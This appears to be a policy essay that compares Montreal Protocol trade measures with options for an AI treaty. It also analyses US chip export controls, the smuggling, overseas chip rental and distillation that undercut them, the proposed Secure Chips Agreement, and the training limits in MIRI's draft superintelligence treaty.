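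### What Article 4 bans

Parties to the Protocol must cut both their production and their consumption of each listed chemical. Article 4 sets out how they must treat states that have not joined. The rules below come from *Article 4*, published by the UN's environment agency, UNEP. Some of the dates come from *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

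| What parties may not do with non-parties | From |
|---|---|
| Import the main CFCs, or halons (used in fire extinguishers) | 1 January 1990 |
| Export those chemicals | 1 January 1993 |
| Import refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosols and other listed goods that contain them | By May 1993 |
| Import or export other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform | August 1993 |
| Import goods made with CFCs but not containing them | Never; in 1993 the parties decided a ban was not feasible |
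| Import or export HCFCs, a less damaging substitute for CFCs | 1 January 2004 |

Parties must also discourage exports of the technology for making and using the chemicals. They may not offer new subsidies, aid or loan guarantees for equipment that would help an outsider produce them.

The 1987 text, also published by UNEP, had weaker limits on exports. It required only developing countries to stop exporting to states outside the treaty. Richer parties could continue, but from 1993 they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their own consumption. A party that made 100 tonnes and exported 30 to a state outside the treaty would have to report consumption of 100 tonnes, not 70. This gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers to join. The parties later banned these exports.

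The parties may trade as usual with a non-party if it submits its data and a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the cuts and the trade rules. UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* lists a decision of this kind on Colombia. The limits therefore apply to states that keep using the chemicals freely, and a state that complies loses no trade by staying out. An AI treaty could offer the same terms to a government that kept to a training cap but refused to join a global institution, which might suit the United States. That government would still have to let others check its data.

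When the parties add a chemical by amendment, Article 4 treats a state that has not ratified the amendment as an outsider for that chemical only. In 1997 the Protocol had 163 parties, but only 72 had ratified the 1992 Copenhagen amendment. For chemicals already on the list, the parties can speed up the cuts by a decision that binds all of them after six months, with no new ratification. An AI treaty would need a similar way to update its limits, because a cap on training could be out of date within a year or two.

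### How every state came to join

Under UNEP's *Article 16*, the Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. The rule did not name any states that had to ratify, unlike the nuclear test ban, which names 44. American industry used about a third of all CFCs, so the treaty could hardly have started without the United States, but no small country could hold it up. It entered into force in 1989.

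Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before 1990. Membership then grew quickly, and by 1997 only 24 states were outside. Together they had about 120 million people, and none was a significant producer of the chemicals. *Montreal Protocol* (2022), an encyclopaedia article, reports 197 parties and describes the ozone treaties as the first in UN history to be universally ratified.

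South Korea is the best evidence that the trade limits worked. Its factories met 36% of its demand for the chemicals in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected switching to substitutes to cost far more than any aid it would receive. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the Protocol threatened its access to American and European markets. It joined in 1992.

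The threat to Korea's exports was weaker than it seemed, though perhaps nobody knew that then. Electronics makers used CFCs mainly as cleaning solvents, which leave little or no trace in the finished product. A ban on Korean circuit boards would therefore have come under the rule on goods made with CFCs. The parties dropped that rule a year after Korea joined, because the cost of detecting such tiny amounts far outweighed the benefit.

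Money persuaded India and China to join. Both had huge domestic markets and said they would join only if richer countries helped pay for the change. In 1990 the parties agreed to create what became the Multilateral Fund, which covers developing countries' extra costs. It started with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million for when India and China joined. Developing countries also got ten more years to make the cuts. These generous terms let China's consumption of the main chemicals nearly double between 1986 and 1994, and India's nearly triple. Some countries built new CFC plants to qualify for more compensation.

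Substitutes were also cheaper than almost anyone in industry had predicted. DuPont, the largest American CFC producer, said in 1986 that it could bring alternatives to market within five years, given the right incentives. Texas Instruments redesigned its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning, and saved over $300,000 a year. China's refrigerator exports fell by 58% between 1988 and 1991, but the Chinese firms that had stopped using CFCs sold more abroad. By then manufacturers had good reason to switch whether or not their governments joined the treaty.

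The OECD considers it "impossible to disaggregate the relative importance of the various factors", which seems right, since the factors all appeared within a few years of each other. It does suggest that funding drew in the largest developing countries first, which left so little of the world market outside the treaty that the trade limits gave almost everyone else a reason to join.

### Why trade limits can change the decision to join

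Under a typical environmental treaty, each state gains from the others' cuts whether or not it makes any itself, so the cheapest choice is to stay out and hope that the others join. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that the Montreal Protocol's trade limits changed this by making it costly to stay out, which helps explain why it worked when climate treaties have not.

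Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten equal states are deciding whether to join a treaty. Joining costs a state 5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all ten join, each gains 10 at a cost of 5, so all are better off. But however many others join, a state loses 4 by joining, because its own membership costs it 5 and brings it only 1.

The example now adds a trade limit that makes an outsider lose 0.8 for each member it can no longer trade with freely. With six members, an outsider loses 4.8, more than the 4 it would lose by joining. Some states can supply most of their own needs, and the example assumes they lose only 0.3 per member. The table shows what each kind of state gains or loses by joining.

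| Other states already in | No trade limits | Trade-dependent state | Self-sufficient state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 3 | −4 | −1.6 | −3.1 |
| 5 | −4 | 0 | −2.5 |
| 6 | −4 | +0.8 | −2.2 |
| 9 | −4 | +3.2 | −1.3 |

The trade-dependent state gains from joining only if more than five others have joined. With five or fewer, the trade limits are too weak, so a treaty that starts with three members may never grow. A minimum for entry into force helps, because no state is bound until enough others have committed. If this treaty took effect only with seven members, each would have six partners, enough to give it a reason to stay.

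The self-sufficient state always loses by joining, though it loses only 1.3 if all nine others are in. Its joining is worth 1 to each of the nine, so if each paid it 0.15, it would join and each of them would still be 0.85 better off. India and China were roughly in this position when they asked for the Fund. Cheaper substitutes also help. If the cost of joining fell from 5 to 2, the self-sufficient state would want to join once four others were in.

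The threat could work only if outsiders believed members would carry it out, even though refusing to trade would hurt members too. Barrett thinks outsiders believed it because members had their own reason to close their markets. Without the bans, CFC production would have moved to non-parties and undone the members' cuts, a problem economists call leakage. He adds that the parties never had to impose the trade limits, which is slightly overstated. The ban on importing CFCs had been in force for about two years when Korea joined, though the ban that threatened Korea's electronics never took effect.

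Barrett doubts that trade limits would transfer easily to climate change. Ozone loss harmed every country, replacing CFCs was fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were best placed to sell the replacements. A problem that costs more to fix would need harsher penalties, and threats become less believable as they become harsher. A country outside the treaty may also regard the penalties as illegitimate and start a trade war. If members expect to face penalties themselves, they may write weaker rules.

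### Access to fish on the high seas

Other treaties also use access as a reward. *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla* (Shepherd 2014) lists the conventions on endangered species and hazardous waste among those that restrict trade with non-parties. The 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement goes further by limiting access to something nobody owns, fish that migrate across the high seas or between the high seas and coastal waters. Regional organisations set the rules for catching these fish, and under Article 8 only states that join the relevant organisation or agree to apply its rules may catch them.

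Article 8 of the UN Fish Stocks Agreement refers to "States", not to parties, and another article requires states outside a regional organisation not to license their ships to catch the fish it manages. Some lawyers objected that this breaks the rule that a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent. *Pacta Tertiis and the Agreement for the Implementation...* (Franckx, 2000) examines the objection article by article and concludes that the agreement binds only its parties, whatever its wording suggests. Inspectors may board a ship whose home state has not joined the regional organisation only if that state is a party to the agreement and so has accepted boarding in advance.

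The parties to a treaty can act against a state outside it only by using powers they already had. For example, a country controls its own ports, so it may close them to fish caught in breach of regional rules. The parties to an AI treaty could likewise decide what to allow into their own markets.

### Certifying countries for AI

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed using market access in this way. A new International AI Organization would set minimum safety standards and certify countries, not individual companies. To qualify, a country would need suitable laws and a regulator able to enforce them. They suggested, for example, licences for models trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips, and expected the training threshold to change over time.

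National regulators would deal with the companies, so that foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to learn trade secrets. Certified countries would ban imports of goods that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them chips, as the United States already does with some buyers.

In the stronger version of the plan, a country must write these bans into its own law before it can be certified. Punishing an outsider usually takes a new political decision each time, and every government would rather leave it to another. Under this plan, the bans would apply automatically, and governments would have to act together to lift them. But the system depends on the countries with the largest markets. Trager and colleagues warn that if one of them left, others might follow, leaving at most the weaker version.

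They point to similar systems in aviation, shipping and banking. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publicly lists countries with weak controls. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This increase is encouraging evidence that outsiders will change their laws to keep access to a market. They acknowledge that nobody can measure money laundering well, so the increase is weaker evidence that the laws work.

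A later review of ideas for an AI treaty, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), cites the proposal. But the only binding AI treaty adopted so far, the Council of Europe's, leaves oversight to each party, and the common standards that certification needs are still incomplete. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that the networks through which countries accept each other's product certificates must still be extended to AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries partly on whether they set conditions for foreign AI services to enter their markets and whether they have issued rulings against or about foreign providers. A country can do both without any international agreement on which countries are safe.

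The plan also leaves out military and intelligence systems, which Trager, Kreps and Harack say need a different approach in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*. National laws have the same gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found exemptions for defence or national security in the EU's AI Act and repeatedly in other jurisdictions. A government could therefore earn a certificate for its companies while its army trained any system it liked. Even a perfect import ban would put little pressure on a programme that sells nothing abroad.

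### What an import ban could stop

The three kinds of trade that the Montreal Protocol covers have close equivalents in AI. Paid access to a foreign model resembles trade in CFCs themselves. A government could forbid companies to sell that access and block payments to the provider. A car or phone with the model built in resembles a refrigerator full of CFCs, and regulators could ask its maker for proof of where the model came from.

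Goods made with the help of a foreign model pose the same problem as Korea's circuit boards. If engineers in an uncertified country use AI to write software or design an engine, the product may show no trace of it. The proposal's ban on goods whose supply chains "embody AI" would formally cover such products, but customs officers would have even less to test than they had with CFCs. Outsiders also know how the ozone ban ended, so the same bluff may not work again. A treaty would do better to ban only the AI services and the products that contain a model.

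Unlike the chemicals covered by the ozone treaty, AI models can be downloaded. A developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and anyone can then copy the file and run the model on their own computers. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and say that export controls would have to develop further. Physical goods can also get past controls. In 1997, when nearly every country had already joined the ozone treaty, the OECD put the illegal trade in ozone-destroying chemicals at 20,000 tonnes a year.

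A ban could still cost a state outside the treaty a good deal of money. Banks, hospitals and large companies would mostly avoid an illegal model, and people who downloaded it for free would pay its developer no subscription fees. The ban would therefore work better as pressure on an AI industry that depends on foreign customers than as protection from a dangerous model, since criminals would need only one copy inside the border to attack computer networks.

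Members would also have to give up something useful. Substitutes for CFCs were often as good and sometimes cheaper, so refusing the old chemicals became easier each year. With a cap on AI training, refusal could become harder. If members kept to the cap and an outsider did not, the outsider's models would pull ahead, and members' companies would press harder for access to them. Members would still have a reason to ban those models, since developers could otherwise move abroad and sell back into the markets they had left, but members would give up more each year by keeping the ban.

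### Trade law

A state may lawfully refuse imports as an act of retorsion unless a trade agreement obliges it to accept them. Most large economies belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules generally forbid import bans and require members to treat each other's products alike. Lawyers disagree about how far these rules cover AI. Where they do, a ban would need to fall under an exception, such as those for measures necessary to protect human life or health, or for action a state "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests.

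WTO panels judge whether a measure is necessary by weighing four things:

- how important its aim is;
- how much it contributes to that aim;
- how much it restricts trade;
- whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available.

Trager and colleagues think that an AI ban based on internationally agreed standards would probably pass the test, provided it reduces the risk. Two parts of the test look harder to meet than they suggest. If anyone can download the banned model, the ban contributes less to safety. An outsider could also argue that members should assess each model separately, because a ban on a whole country shuts out its careful companies too.

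The OECD notes that no state had challenged the ozone treaty's trade limits at the WTO by 1997. It adds that the exemption for states that comply without joining would help to defend the limits, because they then do not discriminate by membership alone. Such an exemption would make an AI treaty safer in law, and could also cover individual companies that pass the same tests. But the ozone treaty offers only limited reassurance, because no WTO panel ever ruled on its trade limits and states were less likely to challenge a treaty that nearly every country supported. They would be much more likely to challenge an AI treaty without the United States or China.

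### Retaliation by a large economy

A large outsider need not wait for a ruling. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, which WTO panels found illegal. The European Union then prepared its own tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, which had been closely contested in the 2000 presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, shortly before the European tariffs were due to start. Barrett uses the case to show that a credible threat can make even the United States comply.

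An outsider can use the same method against a treaty. Suppose nine of the ten states in the example have joined and the tenth is a large economy. Each member has eight partners, so membership is worth 2.4 to it. If the outsider's retaliation lowers each member's payoff by 2.5, leaving becomes slightly better than staying. Once one state leaves, membership is worth only 1.6 to the remaining eight, so they have even more reason to leave. The outsider could speed this up by concentrating its retaliation on one or two members, as the Europeans did with Florida.

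The United States would be well placed to do this, since many foreign companies depend on American software, cloud computing and chips. China could restrict other exports. Both also have home markets big enough to support their AI companies for a long time, which puts them closer to the self-sufficient state in the example. India and China joined the ozone treaty for money, but a sum the size of the Fund's first budget would not persuade a government that expects AI to determine its economic and military position. Such a government would probably want limits on its rivals instead.

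An import ban looks more promising against a medium-sized country whose AI companies earn most of their income abroad, as Korea's electronics makers did. Members would still need to make up enough of the world market for the ban to matter. They could delay it until countries with, say, two thirds of world spending on AI had ratified the treaty, much as the ozone treaty waited for the main users of CFCs. If the United States stayed out, the other countries might never reach that share.

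## US chip export controls: limiting an AI programme without its government's consent

Export bans cut off goods a country needs to buy, rather than threatening its sales abroad as import bans do. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. This is the largest attempt so far to hold back a state's AI programme from outside. China never agreed to the controls, and its companies break no treaty when they get round them. Four years on, Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones, but their best models are only months behind.

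### Who makes the chips

Making an AI chip requires companies in several countries, nearly all of which are the United States or its allies. The table's last column draws mainly on Somala and Bye's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026), which compares Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, with Nvidia, the American market leader.

| Step | Leading suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
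| Designing the chip | Nvidia and other American companies | Huawei's best chip for 2026 has half the performance of Nvidia's H100, from 2022 |
| Lithography, which prints the circuits on silicon | ASML, in the Netherlands | Cannot buy the most advanced machines, and probably won't make its own until after 2030 |
| Fabrication | TSMC, in Taiwan | SMIC cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds the chip data | SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea; Micron, in the United States | Still needs foreign memory |

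Many of these steps have only one to three suppliers in the world. By comparison, each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). This supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build, so a country that loses access cannot quickly build its own.

The US government can stop Nvidia's sales by itself, but it needs other governments' help to control Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories. Japan and the Netherlands have adopted export controls of their own. The United States also claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, wherever the buyer is.

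### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules. Most of the dates below come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts all chips above certain performance levels |
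| October 2023 | BIS tightens the limits and widens their scope |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that also covers some model weights |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China |
| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
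| July 2025 | It lifts the H20 restriction; China then limits H20 imports itself |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to chips in other countries and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

Nvidia responded to the early limits by designing slower chips that fell just below the limits. By April 2026 it was preparing to sell China the H200, which is more powerful than the H20. According to IFP, an American think tank, a new US rule required exporters to certify that their sales to China would not reduce the supply to US customers. That condition protects American buyers but does not limit what China does with the chips.

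The November 2026 rule closed a large gap. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a country such as Malaysia and use them over the internet. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions this way. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in a country under an American arms embargo. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence.

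BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. It applies to the combined total for all such customers of a data centre, and linked data centres count as one, but separate operators could each stay just below it.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. American companies are exempt if they report the shipments.

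### How much computing power China has

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Their share had fallen over time. Google alone owned about 25%. The estimate for Chinese companies leaves out smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a higher figure, counting chips by location rather than by owner. Using customs records, it estimates that about 10% of the computing power added since 2022 is in China, including chips made there, and 72% is in the United States.

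Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output. Huawei's best chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, so Nvidia would produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. If all 1.5 million were Huawei's best chip, they would equal about 750,000 of Nvidia's H100s.

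Memory may be an even tighter limit than fabrication. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall from just under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1% by 2028.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate from satellite images that it has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

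### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range most of China's AI computing power would have been smuggled.

The researchers estimated the number of diverted chips in two ways. On the export side, they added up the chips reported missing or diverted in indictments and news reports, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then allowed for undiscovered cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of dealers by how much each seemed to sell, which gave about 700,000. The two estimates are fairly close, but both depend on guesses about what investigators missed. The researchers assumed that between 10% and 80% of diverted chips had been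 discovered.

Two cases account for most of the known total. American prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company, which passed servers on to China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Most of these allegations have not yet been proved in court, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

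Customs records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, and that they made up between 1% and 40% of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a median estimate of 10%.

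Selling these chips is legal inside China. Dealers advertise them online, and Chinese police have no reason to stop the sales. Enforcement therefore falls on the United States and the countries the chips pass through.

### Rented chips

Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad is even harder to measure. It was generally legal until November 2026, although BIS now disputes the legality of some past arrangements, and Morrison Foerster calls its claims contestable. The Russian technology site ServerNews (2026), in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, cites an estimate that foreign cloud services would give China the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could estimate the amount only to within a range of 670,000 to 9 million. Cloud companies do not publish the true figure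 and may not know it.

If the lower estimates are right, China rented about as much computing power as it smuggled. The November rule could therefore matter more than further limits on shipments, but only if data centres check who their customers really are, because a Chinese company can hide behind a shell company abroad, much as chip smugglers do.

Chinese models can also spread on American hardware without any Chinese company renting it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, cloud companies elsewhere can run the model for their own customers. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services has given Chinese rivals a platform.

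### Distillation

A developer can also save computing power through distillation, in which it sends a competitor's stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The competitor has already paid for the expensive training and experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models, but distillation is common in the industry and not illegal in itself.

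On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

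The American official had an interest in blaming distillation, because the other explanations are that chips are getting past the controls or that Chinese researchers are very good. But distillation does make chip controls less effective. A company with few chips can use it to get fairly close to the best existing model, though it will struggle to get ahead. If the members of an AI treaty capped their own models, an outsider would have no stronger model to learn from and would need more of its own computing power to go further.

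### Did the controls slow China or speed up its chip industry?

Chinese models trail American ones by much less than the difference in hardware would suggest. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the gap at "several months or more". Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (July 2026) reported that it was shrinking. By late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) discussed a gap of up to nine months. *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, by the technology commentator Parekh (2026), described the American lead growing from between three and six months to nine, after Washington and the American laboratories moved against smuggling, overseas rental and distillation within a single month. The nine-month figure is a forecast, because nobody could have measured the effect of a rule that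 was ten days old.

Supporters of the controls can point to Huawei's lag behind Nvidia, which Somala and Bye expect to remain at about four years until 2030. They attribute much of this lag to the ban on selling China advanced lithography machines. Without those machines, Huawei has to make its chips bigger, connect more of them and eventually stack them in layers. Its planned systems will link 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks, but communication slows over such a large group. Nvidia is also likely to stack its chips about two years before Huawei does.

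Critics answer that the controls gave Huawei a captive market. In 2024 Chinese developers still bought Nvidia's slower chips in large numbers, although Huawei's were available. Epoch AI reports that within the next year or so, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China. Huawei now gets the revenue and practical experience that customers would have given Nvidia. Beijing evidently sees the benefit, since it limited H20 imports after Washington allowed them again.

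Both accounts can be right. The controls gave China a stronger reason to make its own chips while denying it the tools to make good ones. The evidence suggests that they will slow China down until about 2030. After that, their effect depends on whether China can build its own lithography machines, which would put it largely beyond the reach of chip controls.

The effect of the controls is also hard to separate from the effect of a shortage of money. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on it in 2025, according to Brookings. Without the controls, Chinese companies would probably own more computing power than they do now, but still less than American companies.

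On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or app, and would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft would have little effect on American developers today, but it would let Beijing withhold Chinese technology that others came to need.

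### Russia

Russia is much weaker than China in both chips and models. TSMC used to make the most advanced Russian-designed processors but stopped after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Russia's own factories use technology about two decades old. Sberbank and Yandex have trained large language models, but these do not compete with the leading American or Chinese ones. The November rule also applies to companies based in Russia, as *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) notes. Russia can still look for smuggled chips or download a Chinese model. A chip embargo would limit Russia more than China as long as China did not supply Russia with chips.

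### How much hardware an outsider needs

An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision commonly used in training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a realistic rate is 40% of that. 1,000 H100s would then perform 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second and complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 16 H100s, which fit in two ordinary servers, the same run would take about five years.

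Better training methods steadily reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this requirement falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer would need 216 times less computing power after three years (6 × 6 × 6).

| Years later | Operations needed | Time with 1,000 H100s | Time with 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
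| 0 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 29 days | 5 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 5 days | 10 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 19 hours | 50 days |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 3 hours | 8 days |

The same pattern holds for a much larger run. If a capability takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today, 1,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach it now and 13 days to reach it three years from now. One of the smaller smuggling cases on Epoch AI's list involved 1,776 H100s.

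Chip controls can therefore keep a country behind the leaders for as long as they keep its hardware behind, because the leaders benefit from better methods too, but they can keep it from reaching any fixed level of capability for only a few years. A lasting lead may be enough if the aim is to win a race. A treaty that treats a certain capability as too dangerous for anyone is harder to enforce, because the number of chips a state outside it would need to reach that capability falls every year until it is too small to control.

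The sixfold rate is uncertain, and an outsider may not get the full benefit. Leading companies keep many of their methods secret, and finding new ones takes computing power. Gregory Allen, an American expert on chip policy, made this point in testimony to Congress about the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model with 2,788,000 hours of chip time, which 2,000 chips could supply in 58 days. At $2 an hour, that comes to under $6 million. Allen saw some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI, but he rejected the conclusion that advanced AI does not need huge numbers of chips, because the reported figure covered only the final run and left out hundreds of earlier experiments.

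That is a good objection if the outsider wants to lead, but a country three years behind can skip most of the experiments by copying published methods, hiring people who know the unpublished ones, or distilling an existing model.

### No duty, no inspection and little information

American export law binds companies that sell the chips, and BIS also applies it to foreign companies that resell them, but it imposes no duty on the Chinese government. A Chinese laboratory that trained a very dangerous model on Huawei chips would not violate any export rule.

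The controls also give nobody the right to inspect a Chinese data centre. Sellers' occasional checks on their customers are a poor substitute. One broker arranged an order worth $120 million for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to confirm that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI nonetheless lists the order's 2,400 chips among those smuggled into China.

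Denying chips to a country can make its programme harder to monitor. When Nvidia sells a chip legally, it knows who bought it and where it was meant to go. Smuggled chips pass through front companies set up to hide that information. Other governments then have to guess how many chips the country has, and plausible estimates for smuggled chips alone differ by more than a million.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

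A supplier could make chip sales conditional on inspection instead of withholding chips altogether. Belfield proposed this as a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT. Its members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to states that accepted the safety standards and monitoring of a new international AI agency. A state that refused could not build up a large stock of new chips, but it could change its mind later and ask the members to reassess it.

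The agreement would grow out of the existing export controls in four steps:

- Members give every advanced chip a unique identity and record its owners in a registry. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to start.
- They track who is responsible for each chip at every stage, and auditors check a random sample.
- They require security features in the chips themselves.
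- They withhold chips from states outside the agency's monitoring.

One proposed feature would show roughly where a chip is. A trusted computer sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Other features could stop buyers from linking chips into large clusters, or make a chip slow down unless it keeps receiving a signed approval. A chip that needs approval would lose its value once smuggled, but few armies would accept one, because they would have to trust a foreign authority to keep approving it.

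Belfield argues that suppliers have their own reasons to join. If they regulate AI companies at home, they will not want to supply a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers by having no rules. Only five members are essential: Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States.

The proposal dates from September 2024, and parts of it are now outdated. Belfield described smuggling as relatively small and insignificant, which is hard to maintain if smuggled chips make up a third of China's computing power. Belfield also argued that chips are hard to stockpile because companies need each new generation to stay competitive. That is true of companies at the frontier, but as training becomes more efficient, a government that wants one capability can achieve it with old chips.

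Belfield thought the agency would probably start without China, and expected countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent the conditions. But the agreement would suit countries like these two best, because they buy large numbers of chips and cannot make their own, which would give them a strong reason to admit inspectors. Chip suppliers should make inspection a condition of sale from the start, since the nuclear suppliers later gave India access to their market without full inspection.

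The agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to advanced chips, which the current controls do not tie to inspection. It is less clear that Beijing wants that access. It turned away H20s it could have bought, though it might value better chips more. The offer would also become less attractive as Huawei's chips improved. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a US choice between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement, and considers a middle path more likely. If the United States does bargain, it could ask for monitoring of the data centres that receive the chips. Without monitoring, it would give up its leverage and still not know how the chips were being used.

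No version of the agreement would work against the United States. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could in theory refuse to supply American companies, but they rely on the United States for much of their defence and for chip designs. Even if they cut off all supplies tomorrow, American data centres would still hold most of the world's AI chips.

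## A draft superintelligence agreement and its rules for states that do not join

A worldwide ban on a dangerous kind of AI fails if one state with enough chips ignores it. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, published a draft treaty that deals with this problem at length. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that no state should build artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe, which might take decades. The draft has fifteen articles and assumes that the United States and China lead. Its parties would deny chips and research to states that do not join, monitor those states and, as a last resort, attack their data centres. Scher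 and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

### Limits on training and chips

The draft limits the number of operations that a developer may use to train a model.

| Training run | What parties must do |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | Nothing |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> | Report it in advance, open the code and data to review, and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
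| More than 10<sup>24</sup> | Prevent it |
| More than 10<sup>23</sup> on further training of an existing model | Prevent it |

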